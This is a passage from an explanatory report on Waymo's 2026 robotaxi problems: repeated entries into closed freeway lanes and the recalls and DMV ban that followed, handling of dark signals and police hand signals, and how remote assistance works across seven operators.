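With H = 30 and Z = 100, the car moves over whenever it estimates the chance of a closure at below 30%. If engineers had set Z to 40, the car would move over even when it was 70% sure that the lane was closed. An outside observer can't tell whether p or Z was too low, because the car drives between the cones in both cases. These numbers are illustrative, and Waymo has not described its planner in this form.

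### The June recall and its remedy

Waymo's Safety Board, which decides on recalls, considered the matter on June 1, asked for more information, and decided on a recall a week later. Recall 26E035 covered 3,871 vehicles with the fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a human driver. NHTSA's letter acknowledging the recall, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), recorded the freeway restriction as an interim measure while Waymo worked on the software.

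Waymo began installing the new software on June 16 and finished on June 29. In an amended filing dated July 2, it listed these changes:

- The software recognises freeway construction zones better and ranks them more appropriately against other freeway hazards.
- The car slows down when it detects that it may be in a construction zone, and it responds better to emergency vehicles there.
- Waymo's operations staff are better at identifying planned construction zones and reducing the chance that a car enters one.
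- Remote agents can do more to help a car that has already entered a freeway construction zone.

The second and fourth changes assume that some cars will still get in. Slowing down greatly shortens the distance those cars need to stop. With braking of 5 m/s², a car needs about 84 m to stop from 65 mph but only about 13 m from 25 mph, not counting reaction time. If a worker stepped out from behind a machine 40 m ahead, the slower car could stop well short of them, but the faster one could not. Help from a remote agent matters because the car's usual fallback, stopping, would leave it among construction vehicles, while driving out means crossing the cones again into fast traffic.

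The change in priorities is the hardest to get right. The car should not enter a closed lane to avoid ordinary merging traffic, but the software has to allow it in an emergency. A human driver about to be hit by a truck, for example, should swerve into the closed lane if it is empty. A ban on crossing a line of cones would be simple to program, but it would prevent this.

One of the May cases may have prompted the improved response to emergency vehicles. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a couple in San Francisco whose robotaxi sped through a freeway construction zone while police chased it. In the filing, Waymo did not connect this part of the remedy to any particular incident.

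Waymo started returning cars to freeways on June 25, four days before the last car received the software update. The filing does not show whether any of the returning cars lacked the update. The return was probably gradual, since Holt (2026) was still reporting it as news on July 29 in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*.

### Eleven more entries in the autumn

Eight more incidents occurred in closed freeway lanes from October 1 to November 6. Wilkins reports that they involved both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's system, so the problem extended beyond the cars in the June recall. On November 6, Waymo issued a software update meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". Three days later, three cars entered freeway lanes that crews had closed with cones.

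The California DMV described a different group of three cars. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that three cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on November 5. If both dates are right, these cars are among the eight, and two separate groups of three entered closed lanes within five days.

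On November 6, the day of the software update, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco came up behind a rolling roadblock. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, explains that one or more California Highway Patrol cars switch on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can pass. This opens a gap in the traffic ahead, where officers can remove debris or clear a crash. The Waymo tried to get past. Rivers reports that it drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked it, and a video shows an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down.

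A rolling roadblock uses a moving patrol car to close every lane, without cones or signs. It can't be on a map, and public work-zone data are unlikely to include a closure that lasts a few minutes. The only evidence is the patrol car's behaviour. Software that classifies the car as a slow vehicle will try to pass it, which is the right response to most slow vehicles. Hogan was confused by his first traffic break, but he slowed down because an officer swerving with the lights on plainly did not want to be overtaken. He doubts that the Waymo would have hit anything, but points out that there may be people on the road ahead of the patrol car who believe the road is closed.

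### The freeway ban and the second recall

On November 11, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways. The restriction applies to the company's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing (*DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways*, 2026). The public learned of it on November 17, and Waymo said the same day that it had stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists the five areas that had freeway service as the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The DMV has no authority in Phoenix, Miami or Austin, but Waymo had good reason to stop there as well, since the April entries happened in Phoenix.

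DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said the hazard was "imminent" because the cars kept entering active zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present". Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that the department reached this conclusion despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions.

Waymo replied that the Route 101 entries involved no injuries or collisions, and it reported none from the other autumn incidents either. Potter writes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and has cited its overall crash record to defend itself in earlier disputes.

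Eleven entries without a collision are too few to show that the risk was low. If each entry had a 20% chance of ending in a collision, there would still be about a 9% chance of seeing none in eleven. At the usual 95% confidence level, the record rules out only a risk above roughly 24% per entry. The true risk may be far smaller, especially if the cars reliably brake for people and machines. The DMV did not have to wait for a collision to find out, and waiting would have been wrong because there were workers on foot behind the cones.

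Thirteen robotaxis entered closed freeway zones in the spring and eleven in the autumn, often several on the same day. Isolated faults would be spread more evenly, so the clusters suggest that when one car misreads a closure, others that reach it are likely to do the same.

Waymo filed recall 26E086 on November 19, together with the recall on police officers directing traffic. It covers all 4,488 cars with the fifth- or sixth-generation system. In unusual circumstances, a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it, according to Waymo's description of the defect, as reported in Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Wilkins quotes a different phrase, "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, and credits it to the DMV, but his link leads to the recall filing. If the wording is Waymo's, the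 company was still describing a recognition problem five months after a remedy that was supposed to improve recognition.

Waymo had no final remedy when it filed the recall, and Rivers reported on November 30 that the company was still working on one. For now, the cars stay off freeways except in tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. Potter reports that before the cars return to freeways, the DMV wants proof that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. That demand is broader than the recall, so a fix for coned lanes alone would probably not be enough. The DMV has given no timetable.

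### How to tell whether a rare fault is gone

Waymo took three sets of measures against this problem in 2026, and cars entered closed lanes after each of them.

| Measure | Next reported entries |
|---|---|
| After April 20: freeway restrictions, then better awareness of closures | May 18, seven cars |
| June 16–29: new software and operating procedures | October 1 to November 6, eight incidents |
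| November 6: software update to reduce exposure to closed lanes | November 9, three cars |

The middle row is the strongest evidence of a failed fix, because Waymo stated that every car capable of driverless operation had the June software by June 29. The April measures responded to missed ramp signs, while the May cars drove between cones, so Waymo may have dealt with one fault and then encountered another. For November, Wilkins does not say whether the three cars had already received the update. From its stated purpose, the update also appears to have been meant to keep cars away from closures, which would not help a car that reached one anyway.

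The totals before and after the June remedy are similar, with 13 entries in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18 and 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. The remedy may still have helped, because the fleet was larger in the autumn and Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. The later count starts on October 1, so the record for July, August and September is unclear. A proper comparison would require the number of closures the cars encountered in each period, including those they handled correctly.

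Waiting to see whether a fault returns is a weak test when the fault is rare. The spring entries fell on three days, or roughly one day every two weeks. If such days come at random and freeway driving stays constant, there is about a 50% chance of nine days without an incident even if the fix does nothing. Waymo took nine days from the first installation in June to the first return to freeways. It would take six weeks without an incident to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all, and about 14 months to show that it had fallen by nine-tenths.

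Companies therefore test fixes in other ways. Engineers can replay recordings of the failures, vary them in a simulator and set out cones on a closed course. These tests can show that the new software handles the closures that caused the recall. They are less informative about closures nobody has thought of, such as those with a different cone layout or merge point. The thirteen entries occurred on three days, so they may involve only a handful of separate closures, which would leave engineers few examples to build a fix on. Waymo's school-bus fix has had similar problems.

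The tests with specialists behind the wheel offer better evidence if Waymo counts closures instead of miles. If the cars handled 300 closures in a row without a wrong entry, Waymo could say with 95% confidence that they fail at fewer than one in a hundred. But that may not be enough to show that new software is better than the software Waymo had just recalled. If the fleet passed 1,000 freeway closures a week in the autumn, a figure chosen only for illustration, its eleven wrong entries in 40 days would mean a failure at about one closure in 500. Waymo would then need around 1,500 closures in a row without a wrong entry to show an improvement.

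## Dark signals, flashing signals and officers directing traffic

A robotaxi can usually detect a closed lane from added objects such as cones or a sign, but it has to detect a dark signal from the absence of a light. Its map shows traffic lights at the junction, but its cameras detect no red, yellow or green. The car has to work out why before it can choose which rule to follow. If a police officer starts directing traffic there, the rule changes again.

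### Reading a traffic light

Lidar can measure where a traffic light is, but the car needs a camera to tell which lamp is lit. Developers store the position of each traffic light in the car's map, because searching the whole image for small coloured discs would produce many false matches from brake lights, shop signs and reflections of the same colours. The software uses the car's position and heading to calculate where the light should appear in the image, then examines that area. A classifier, a program trained on labelled images, decides whether the light is red, yellow, green or unlit.

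Google engineers Nathaniel Fairfield and Chris Urmson described this approach in *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection* (2011). By then, they had mapped more than four thousand lights. Their map also recorded which movements each light controls, so that a car would not drive straight ahead on a green left-turn arrow.

A standard 12-inch (30 cm) traffic-signal lamp 100 m away is about 12 pixels wide if the camera spreads 4,000 pixels over a 60-degree view. An error of half a degree in the car's estimate of its heading moves the lamp's expected position by almost 90 cm at that distance, or about three lamp widths. The software therefore has to search an area larger than the light, which lets in some of the false matches that the map was supposed to exclude.

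A single image is also not enough, because many LED lamps pulse too fast for people to notice, and a camera with a short exposure can catch one while it is off. Flashing signals take longer to identify. Under federal standards they flash 50 to 60 times a minute and stay lit for half to two-thirds of each cycle, so a working lamp can be off for up to 0.6 seconds. A car travelling at 30 mph covers 8 m in that time. Software that decides too quickly could mistake a flashing red for a steady red or a dead signal.

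### Why the car may see no light

If the cameras detect no lit lamp, the signal may have lost power, something such as a tall truck may be hiding it, or the classifier may have missed it, which can happen when the sun is low behind the signal.

The most dangerous mistake is to treat a hidden red light as a dead one. The car stops, finds a gap and enters the junction while drivers on the cross street have a green light and no reason to slow down. In the opposite mistake, the car waits for a dead signal to turn green and holds up traffic.

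Other evidence can help separate these explanations. If lidar pulses reach the signal's housing and come back, nothing solid is blocking the view, and the lamp is either off or too faint for the camera. A second signal for the same direction also helps, and federal standards require at least two for the main movement at a junction. But a truck or low sun can affect both at once, so two missing lights are weaker evidence than two independent observations. Dark street lamps and shop windows point to a power cut. A stream of cross traffic passing at full speed suggests that those drivers have a green light, although some drivers also speed through dead signals.

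A completely dark junction usually means that the power is out. Signal cabinets contain a monitor that switches the lights to flashing red when it detects certain faults, such as green lights in conflicting directions, but the lights can't flash without power or a backup battery. In a power cut, neighbouring junctions are likely to be dark too, which is useful information for a car that can receive it.

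### The rules for dark and flashing signals

The California Vehicle Code treats the three cases differently:

| Signal | What a driver must do |
|---|---|
| Dark | Stop at the junction, then proceed with caution when it is safe |
| Flashing red | Stop at the line, then follow the rules for a stop sign |
| Flashing yellow | Proceed with caution, without having to stop |

Traffic engineers can set a signal to flash yellow for the main road and red for the side street, so a car on the side street has to yield to cross traffic that may not slow down. If the software treated every flashing red as a four-way stop, it would wrongly predict that drivers on the main road would stop and let the car take its turn.

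At a dark signal, drivers from every direction have to stop. The code also requires a driver to yield to a vehicle that has already entered the junction from another street. If two vehicles enter at the same time from different streets, the one on the left yields to the one on its right. The state's driver handbook adds the convention that the first vehicle to arrive goes first. These rules make a dark signal work much like a four-way stop, and Waymo says it designed its cars to treat dark signals that way.

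### Taking turns

A car without a human driver can handle a four-way stop in these steps:

1. It stops at the line and records which vehicles are already waiting and which are still approaching.
2. It puts the vehicles in order of arrival. If two arrive too close together to separate, it gives the turn to the one on the right.
3. It waits for pedestrians and for any vehicle still in the junction. If it wants to turn left, it also yields to oncoming traffic.
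4. When its turn comes, it creeps forward. This improves its view and shows other drivers that it means to go.
5. If they wait, it accelerates across. If one of them pulls out, it stops before their paths cross.

The order is less certain in practice than in the list. Drivers who roll through without stopping have no clear arrival time, and a waiting van can hide the car behind it. If four vehicles arrive together, each has another on its right, so the rule requires all of them to yield. Hogan writes that when the lights fail, drivers work out their own order by nodding, waving or edging forward. A robotaxi has no driver to nod or wave, so it has to communicate mainly through its movement.

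In 2009, one of Google's test cars could not get through a four-way stop because it kept waiting for human drivers to stop completely, while they kept inching forward, Matt Richtel and Conor Dougherty reported in The New York Times in 2015. If a car always yields, and the chance that another driver takes its turn is q each time, it loses an average of q/(1 − q) turns before it gets across. That is one turn if half of the drivers push in, and nine if nine in ten do. At four seconds a turn, nine lost turns add 36 seconds. Creeping forward reduces the delay because it makes other drivers less likely to push in.

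A robotaxi can also crash by going too readily. NHTSA's *Report 30270-14011* (2026) describes a crash in San Francisco in February 2026. A Waymo car had stopped at a stop sign, and a southbound car crossed in front of it and left the junction. The Waymo then moved forward and collided with a southbound SUV. The report lists a speed of 17 mph, property damage and no injuries. The Waymo had to wait for the SUV unless the SUV also had a stop sign, in which case the SUV may have gone out of turn. Either way, the first car's departure did not show that the next driver would stop. Predicting whether the next driver will stop is often a robotaxi's main problem at a dead signal.

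### Wide roads and drivers who do not stop

Cities tend to put traffic lights on busy roads, so a dead signal often creates a four-way stop at an intersection too busy for one. With several lanes each way, a car may have to keep track of eight or more vehicles at the front of their lanes, some out of sight. Human drivers usually cross in groups rather than in an exact order, with vehicles in neighbouring lanes moving together. A robotaxi has to recognise when its group is moving, because waiting for a separate turn would hold up everyone behind it.

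A wider road also leaves the car exposed for longer. A 5 m car that starts from rest and accelerates at 1.5 m/s² needs about 4 seconds to clear a two-lane street and 6 seconds to clear a six-lane road. A driver approaching at 35 mph without noticing the dead signal covers 63 m in the first case and 93 m in the second. The robotaxi can start safely only if nobody is that close, or if there is good reason to expect the approaching driver to stop.

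That reason often comes late, because drivers who brake at a comfortable 3 m/s² from 35 mph need only 41 m to stop and may not start slowing until they are that close. On the six-lane road, the robotaxi can't tell for more than three seconds whether an approaching vehicle will brake or run the junction. A steady stream of such vehicles could keep it waiting indefinitely. Creeping out slightly gives approaching drivers something to react to, and the robotaxi can still stop before it reaches their lane.

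Junctions also handle less traffic this way. If one vehicle enters every four seconds, 900 get through the whole junction in an hour. With a working signal, one lane alone can carry that many if a vehicle leaves every two seconds and the light is green half the time. Queues therefore grow quickly on main roads after the lights fail. A robotaxi that waits 30 seconds at the line for advice may take up about seven vehicles' turns, unless the drivers around it go first.

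### Why Waymo's cars asked for confirmation

Waymo's cars treat dark signals as four-way stops, but they sometimes send a confirmation check before crossing. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, which Waymo published after the San Francisco blackout of December 20, 2025, says that the company set up these checks "out of an abundance of caution" during its early deployment. Waymo does not give the wording of the checks or say what triggers them. In the Austin school-bus case, the car sent a yes-or-no question about what it was seeing, and a check at a dark signal may similarly ask whether the lights are out.

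A simple calculation shows why such a check made sense. Let d be the share of signals that are dead at a given moment, and m the chance that a car sees no light at a signal that is working. If a dead signal never appears lit, the probability that a signal with no visible light is really dead is

P = d / (d + (1 − d)m)

Suppose that on an ordinary day one signal in 10,000 is dead and the car fails to see one working signal in 1,000. When a signal looks dark to the car, the chance that it is actually dead is then only about 9%. A car that relied on its own reading and went ahead would usually be crossing at a working signal without knowing its colour. A remote agent looking at the same camera images may spot a lamp that the classifier missed, but not one hidden behind a truck.

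During an outage that leaves 60% of an area's signals dead, P rises to 99.9% for the same observation, and asking a person adds almost nothing. These inputs are illustrative, but the effect does not depend on their exact values. As long as the car rarely misses a working light, P is still 98% when only one signal in 20 is dead.

Without outage information, every car in the fleet has to approach each dark junction as an isolated case. On December 20 the cars' requests for checks arrived faster than Waymo's agents could answer them, and some cars waited at junctions for a reply. At a later city hearing, Chinmay Jain, Waymo's director of product for driving behaviour, attributed this to the scale of the blackout and the system's "cautious approach to intersections with fully dark traffic signals", according to The Voice of San Francisco. Early in the outage, the cars had mostly treated the junctions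 as four-way stops and driven on, but requests built up into the evening as they met more dark signals. Nightfall may have made things worse, since an unlit signal on an unlit street is hard for a camera to detect.

Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, which shows that they could handle them in large numbers. A success rate can't be calculated from this figure because the company did not say how many crossings needed a remote agent or how many attempts ended with a car stuck at the stop line.

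Waymo's remedy was a fleet-wide update that gives the cars information about regional outages so that they can cross "more decisively". In the formula, the update raises d inside the affected area. It should work best in the middle of a long outage. At the edges, and when the power is coming back, outdated information could make a car too quick to treat a signal as dark. If the lights are working again but the car still has the area marked as dark, it will mistake a hidden red light for a dead one and may not request help. Camera detections of a lit lamp therefore have to override the outage information, which also needs to expire quickly.

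Waymo could also reduce the number of checks by passing one agent's answer to every car approaching the same junction, though it has not said whether it does this. A wrong answer would affect several cars, so the software would still have to compare the answer with each car's sensor data.

Other operators have disclosed less about dead signals. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on X after the blackout that the company's robotaxis had been unaffected. Tesla's cars in San Francisco had human drivers behind the wheel at the time, so this doesn't show how the software would perform alone. No operator, including Waymo, has published how often its cars request human help with a dead signal, which is the figure needed to compare them.

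### Recognising an officer and reading the gestures

In the December blackout, police had to direct traffic by hand at some dark junctions. California drivers must obey traffic signals unless a police or traffic officer directs otherwise, so an officer can stop cars at a green light or wave them through a red one. This rule is simple to program, but it is harder to determine who is an officer and what a gesture means.

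A uniform is the most obvious evidence of authority, but a rain jacket or high-visibility vest may cover it, and the person directing traffic may be a city parking officer instead of a police officer. Software can also use where the person is in the junction and how other drivers respond. Many people who wave their arms near a road, such as someone hailing a taxi, have no authority over traffic. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if a person who isn't an officer waves it through a red light.

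It makes sense for a robotaxi to require much stronger evidence of a person's authority before obeying a signal to go than a signal to stop. A car that wrongly obeys a bystander's signal to stop usually loses a little time, while one that wrongly obeys a signal to go may drive into cross traffic. For the same reason, it makes sense for the car to keep checking for other vehicles even after a real officer has waved it forward.

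To read a gesture, software typically finds the person in the camera image, estimates the positions of the shoulders, elbows, wrists and other joints, and follows them over time. A single frame can mislead, because an arm rising to signal "stop" may look the same as an arm halfway through a wave. The software then has to work out whom the officer is addressing, since an officer may hold back traffic on one street with one hand while waving cars out of the next street with the other. If two cars wait side by side 20 m away, pointing at one instead of the other changes the direction of the officer's arm by only about 10 degrees.

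Training examples of traffic gestures are scarce compared with ordinary driving footage. *Traffic Control Gesture Recognition for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wiederer, Bouazizi and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public dataset of 250 recorded sequences of actors performing the gestures. Each lasts 16 to 90 seconds, for a total of little more than six hours at most. Real officers also improvise, hold torches at night and turn their backs on traffic they have already stopped. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its cars. This training can make officers' signals easier for the cars to interpret, but the cars must also interpret signals from officers who haven't had it.

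Some instructions conflict with limits unrelated to perception. Hogan raises the case of an officer who directs a robotaxi onto a freeway where it isn't allowed to drive. Since November 2026, this could happen to any Waymo car without a human driver. The car would break the limit by obeying, but it may block the junction the officer is trying to clear if it refuses. A remote agent could look for another way out, but the officer would have to hold traffic in the meantime.

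### Remembering an instruction

After stopping a line of cars, an officer may turn to the other street for half a minute, and the drivers are supposed to remain stopped until it is their turn. A robotaxi therefore has to keep following the instruction after the gesture ends, even when it can no longer see the officer.

Suppose a 12 m bus crosses between the car and the officer at 5 m/s. It blocks the view for 2.4 seconds. If an officer holds each street for an average of 40 seconds and could release it at any moment, the probability that the order still applies after t seconds out of sight is

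P = e^(−t/40)

After 2.4 seconds, P is 94%, so a car that treated losing sight of the officer as permission to move would be wrong nearly 19 times out of 20. The true probability is probably higher, because the officer must have let the bus through and is unlikely to release both streets at once.

The car can't rely on this memory indefinitely, though. Once the officer has been out of sight for 30 seconds, P has fallen to 47%, and the officer may have left. If the car keeps waiting for a wave from someone who has gone, it will block traffic itself. But a P of 47% doesn't justify driving off. The car needs other evidence that the order has ended, such as working lights or steady movement in the neighbouring lane, or it can ask a remote agent.

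### The November 2026 recall

Waymo's recall on manual traffic control came after a failure of this kind. According to the Reuters story in Claims Journal, a Waymo car followed an officer's directions, something temporarily obstructed the officer, and then there was a collision. The story does not give the crash's location or date, what the car hit, or whether anyone was hurt. It is also unclear from the story whether "obstructed" means that the car lost sight of the officer or that something prevented the officer from signalling.

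This, together with the description in Rivers of cars that failed to stay stopped, suggests that the car stopped correctly, lost the officer's signal and then moved before the officer released it. If so, the software recognised the officer and understood the gesture, but did not follow the instruction for long enough.

The cars in the school-bus recall also stopped correctly and then started too early, but because another rule overrode the reason for waiting. With the officer, the evidence for waiting apparently disappeared from view. Requiring a car to stay stopped until it has positive evidence that the reason for the stop has ended could address both problems. Waymo has said that its new software makes the cars respond better to manual commands from police and other emergency personnel at intersections, but not whether the software requires such evidence.

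Waymo finished installing the update on November 6, 2026, and filed the recall thirteen days later. The recall covered the same cars as the one for closed freeway lanes. Every affected car already had the update when the public learned of the defect, so Waymo did not need to take any off the road because of it.

Installing a fix on every car does not show that it works, as the freeway remedy of June 2026 demonstrated. This fault may be even harder to test on public roads, because a car has to meet an officer directing traffic and then lose sight of that officer at the wrong moment. Waymo can stage the scene on a closed course with a person in uniform and a bus, and vary how long the bus blocks the car's view, where the officer stands and what the cross traffic does. The trials would be most informative if the officer sometimes walked away while out of sight, because a car that has learned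 only to keep waiting would pass every trial in which the officer stays.

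## How remote assistance works, from the car's question to its next move

A robotaxi can send a request to a remote agent when it has lost sight of an officer or can't tell whether a signal is dead. It can also do this when it is behind a delivery truck on a two-lane street and can't tell whether the truck has parked, because its hazard lights are on but traffic is queueing further ahead. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), a public description of its remote assistance, explains what the agent sees and how the car uses the answer. The company's February 2026 letter to Markey adds details about timing and staffing.

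### What triggers a request

Companies differ in when their cars ask for remote help. Waymo's cars send a request in ambiguous situations where more context might help, even if the software could confidently proceed alone. A Motional car that meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point stops safely, then sends a description of the scene and a proposed plan. May Mobility's agents approve or suggest driving choices that may take the vehicle outside its pre-approved behaviour. Under such a rule, a car might need approval to enter the oncoming lane even after it has correctly worked out that a truck blocking its lane is parked. At Tesla, passengers can also call for help.

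A car that asks early can keep driving during much of the delay. At 25 mph, a car that sends its request 100 m before the truck will reach it in about nine seconds, which may be long enough to get an answer. If the car stops behind the truck before asking, the traffic behind it has to wait too.

Remote assistance doesn't help with a mistake the software doesn't detect. If the software confidently mistakes a closed lane for an open one, it sends no request and the car drives in. Waymo's agents do not watch cars between requests, and Tesla's connect to a vehicle only when internal software assigns them one. Zoox says its staff monitor the fleet, but they give guidance only after a car requests it.

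In his letter asking Waymo for information, Markey (2026) compared remote agents to aircraft dispatchers, whose profession is regulated. Waymo objected that dispatchers follow a flight for its whole journey, while its agents usually deal with a car for seconds. That distinction is fair, but it also means that Waymo's agents can't notice a problem the car has missed, as a dispatcher can for a pilot.

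### While the car waits

Waymo's system matches the request with a free agent certified for that type of question. Before the agent answers, the truck may pull away or its driver may start unloading, and either event can settle the question.

Waymo says the average time from request to answer, including transmission and the agent's review, is "a matter of seconds". An average that short can still include some long waits. If 99 requests in 100 took 8 seconds and the other took three minutes, the average would be under 10 seconds. Those rare long waits cause the stoppages, and they become more common when many cars send requests at once, as they did in the San Francisco blackout.

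### What the agent sees

The agent sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D picture of what the car has detected. The agent can also rewind the video. Rewinding may be the most useful tool when a delivery truck is blocking the lane, because footage from 20 seconds earlier might show the driver carrying a parcel into a building. The 3D picture helps the agent find the car's mistakes. If a cyclist appears in the video but not in the 3D picture, the car probably hasn't detected the cyclist.

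Zoox's tool also lets agents know what sounds the car detects and what its planned next move is. Motional restricts its agents to exterior cameras and sensors, so they can't see or hear inside the cabin. Some of Waymo's agents check whether a car is occupied or clean, which suggests they can see inside.

The remote agent relies on the car's own cameras, so they may be much better than the car at recognising that a truck has parked, but no better at telling whether an oncoming car is hidden behind it.

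### The forms an answer can take

Waymo's cars and agents communicate mainly through questions and answers. For the harder scenes, agents can also change the car's options or suggest a route:

| Agent's answer | Example with the delivery truck | What the car still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | The truck is parked | Whether and how to pass |
| Lane closure | The truck's lane is closed | Which other lane to use, and when |
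| Lane choice | Use the lane to the left | When to move over, and at what speed |
| Proposed path | Follow this route around the truck | Whether the route is safe, and when to start |

In Waymo's example of a question, the car has detected cones in an unusual layout but needs an agent to identify which lane they are meant to close. In its example of a proposed path, a narrow street was blocked, and an agent guided a car across a private driveway to make room for a truck to pass. Waymo's cars don't normally drive across private driveways, and no sensor could have supplied the judgement that this restriction should be set aside.

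Proposing a path demands the most from the agent. A 2.1 m wide car in a 3 m gap has 45 cm to spare on each side, which lidar can measure reliably but a person looking at video can't. It therefore makes sense for the agent to suggest the general route and for the software to calculate the exact one.

Motional reduces the agent's work further by presenting the car's plan for approval. The agent can accept it or suggest another, such as making two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked pick-up area instead of waiting for it to clear. Approving a plan takes less time than drawing one, though an agent who approves hundreds of good plans may stop checking closely for bad ones. Motional also uses the reviewed plans as training data so that its cars will need less help with similar scenes.

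### How the car checks the answer

The answer must still be current when it reaches the car. May Mobility's system blocks expired commands so that a car doesn't act on an answer to a scene that no longer exists. The ADS then compares the advice with its own sensor data. In *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, the transport writer Andrew Miller (2026) gives the example of an agent who tells a car that the right lane is closed and the left lane is open. If the car detects an obstacle in the left lane, it can request clarification or refuse to move. The car keeps checking during the manoeuvre. Waymo says it verifies in every software release that its cars reject unsafe paths.

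This check works much better for some errors than for others. Let p be the car's own estimate, before it receives the answer, of the chance that the answer will be wrong, and let a be the agent's accuracy. If the car combines the two properly, the chance that the answer is wrong becomes

P = p(1 − a) / (p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a)

Suppose agents are right 98% of the time. The car estimates a 60% chance that the truck ahead is only queueing, and the agent replies that it is parked. The chance that it is queueing falls to about 3%, so the car should accept the answer. Suppose instead that the agent proposes a path and the car estimates a 99.9% chance that a cyclist is in it. Even after the agent's answer, that chance is still about 95%, so the car should refuse. These figures are illustrative, and no operator has published how its software weighs an agent's answer against the car's own sensors.

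The car's ability to refuse a helper's guidance therefore protects well against a path that would hit something the car can plainly detect, but poorly against a wrong answer to the car's question, because the car asks when its own evidence is weak. This is how a car in Austin could accept a helper's wrong answer about a school bus.

Koopman argues that an agent who tells the car the colour of a traffic light is doing part of the driving. Waymo calls such information "one additional input", and he replies that an accelerator pedal is also just one input to a modern car's computer. The calculation supports him when the car can't work out the answer itself, because the agent's answer then largely determines what the car does. He also suggests that Waymo's cars could count as Level 2 for the tens of seconds that a request lasts. That label fits badly because Level 2 requires a person to supervise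 the driving constantly and be ready to take over, and Waymo's agents have no brake control.

### Waymo's agents and the Event Response Team

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any moment, about half in the United States and half in the Philippines. They worked from four centres, in Arizona, Michigan and two Philippine cities. If one centre fails, the system reassigns its work to the others.

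Waymo had 3,000 cars and one agent on duty for every 43 of them, though some of the cars would have been parked or charging. Keeping 70 agents on duty around the clock takes 11,760 hours of work a week, so each hour of an agent's work covered about 34 rides and 340 miles of driving. Waymo would need nearly 300 people working 40-hour weeks to fill those hours, before allowing for holidays and training.

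Rogers (2026) reports in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* that a bill in Washington, DC, would let the city's taxi regulator set the number of cars per remote operator and limit operators' hours. A fixed ratio would be a crude limit, since a car that rarely needs help takes up little of an agent's time. Waymo says software improvements have reduced requests for help per mile and that it will adjust staffing accordingly.

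Waymo trains agents with lectures, simulations built from recorded events, and supervised work on live requests. Agents must pass a test for each type of request before they can answer it alone, and they must requalify every six months. The company scores them on correctness and speed. An agent who makes a mistake loses certification immediately and must retrain before returning to live work.

In 2025 the testing company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance programme, which included a visit of several days to one centre, and confirmed that the programme followed an industry guide to remote assistance. The audit also covered whether Waymo's agents were assisting the cars, as the guide defines assistance, or driving them. It provides some assurance about procedures, but Waymo reported no error rate from it.

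The most experienced agents belong to the Event Response Team, which is based entirely in the US. They deal with collisions, police, passengers after an incident, and towing. Only they can use the 2 mph tool to move a stopped car onto the shoulder. At that speed, a car takes about 17 seconds to travel 15 m. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) describes this as a limited ability to move a car remotely, which is reasonable even though the agent can't steer freely.

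Remote agents also help after a collision, as they did in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, 2026. An empty Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a nine-year-old pupil who had run out between queueing vehicles near a school. She reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the car stopped in its lane. An agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to move to the kerb, where it stayed until police arrived.

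Waymo says an alert to confirm a collision should reach an agent in about 100 milliseconds, and that the car is designed to pull over whether or not the agent confirms it. In Santa Monica, though, the car pulled over after an agent directed it to. A person may have been better at judging when to move, because a child had just been lying in the road beside the car.

### How the seven companies differ

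Tesla is the only one of the seven companies that told Markey its remote staff may take direct control:

| Company | Remote driving | Where agents work | Driving licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | No | Coppell, Texas, and Pittsburgh | US |
| May Mobility | No | Ann Arbor, Michigan | US |
| Motional | No | Las Vegas | US, with a few exceptions for disability |
| Nuro | No | US | US |
| Tesla | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort | Austin and Palo Alto | US, held for at least three years |
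| Waymo | No, apart from the unused 2 mph tool | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | US or Philippine |
| Zoox | No | US | US |

Before taking over a car, a Tesla agent can try smaller interventions, such as nudging it a short way forwards or backwards, changing its destination or rebooting its system. The nudge resembles Waymo's 2 mph tool. Tesla's software checks the connection and the vehicle's condition before accepting commands, and limits speed and acceleration. Miller writes that the Chinese companies Baidu and WeRide also use remote drivers.

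Remote driving can help when a car has stopped across a junction and can't find a path. A Tesla agent may be able to drive it clear, while a company that only gives advice may have to send someone. But an agent's steering mistake can move the car directly, and an intruder who broke into the system might be able to move it too. Aurora says its trucks avoid the risk from intruders because nobody can steer them from outside.

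Shifts and breaks also vary by company. Aurora's agents work 12-hour day or night shifts, while May Mobility's work under eight hours and take a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes. Tesla's spend about 7.5 hours a shift in the seat. Long shifts seem a poor fit for a job that alternates between waiting and quick decisions, but none of the companies gave figures for how agents' accuracy changes during a shift.

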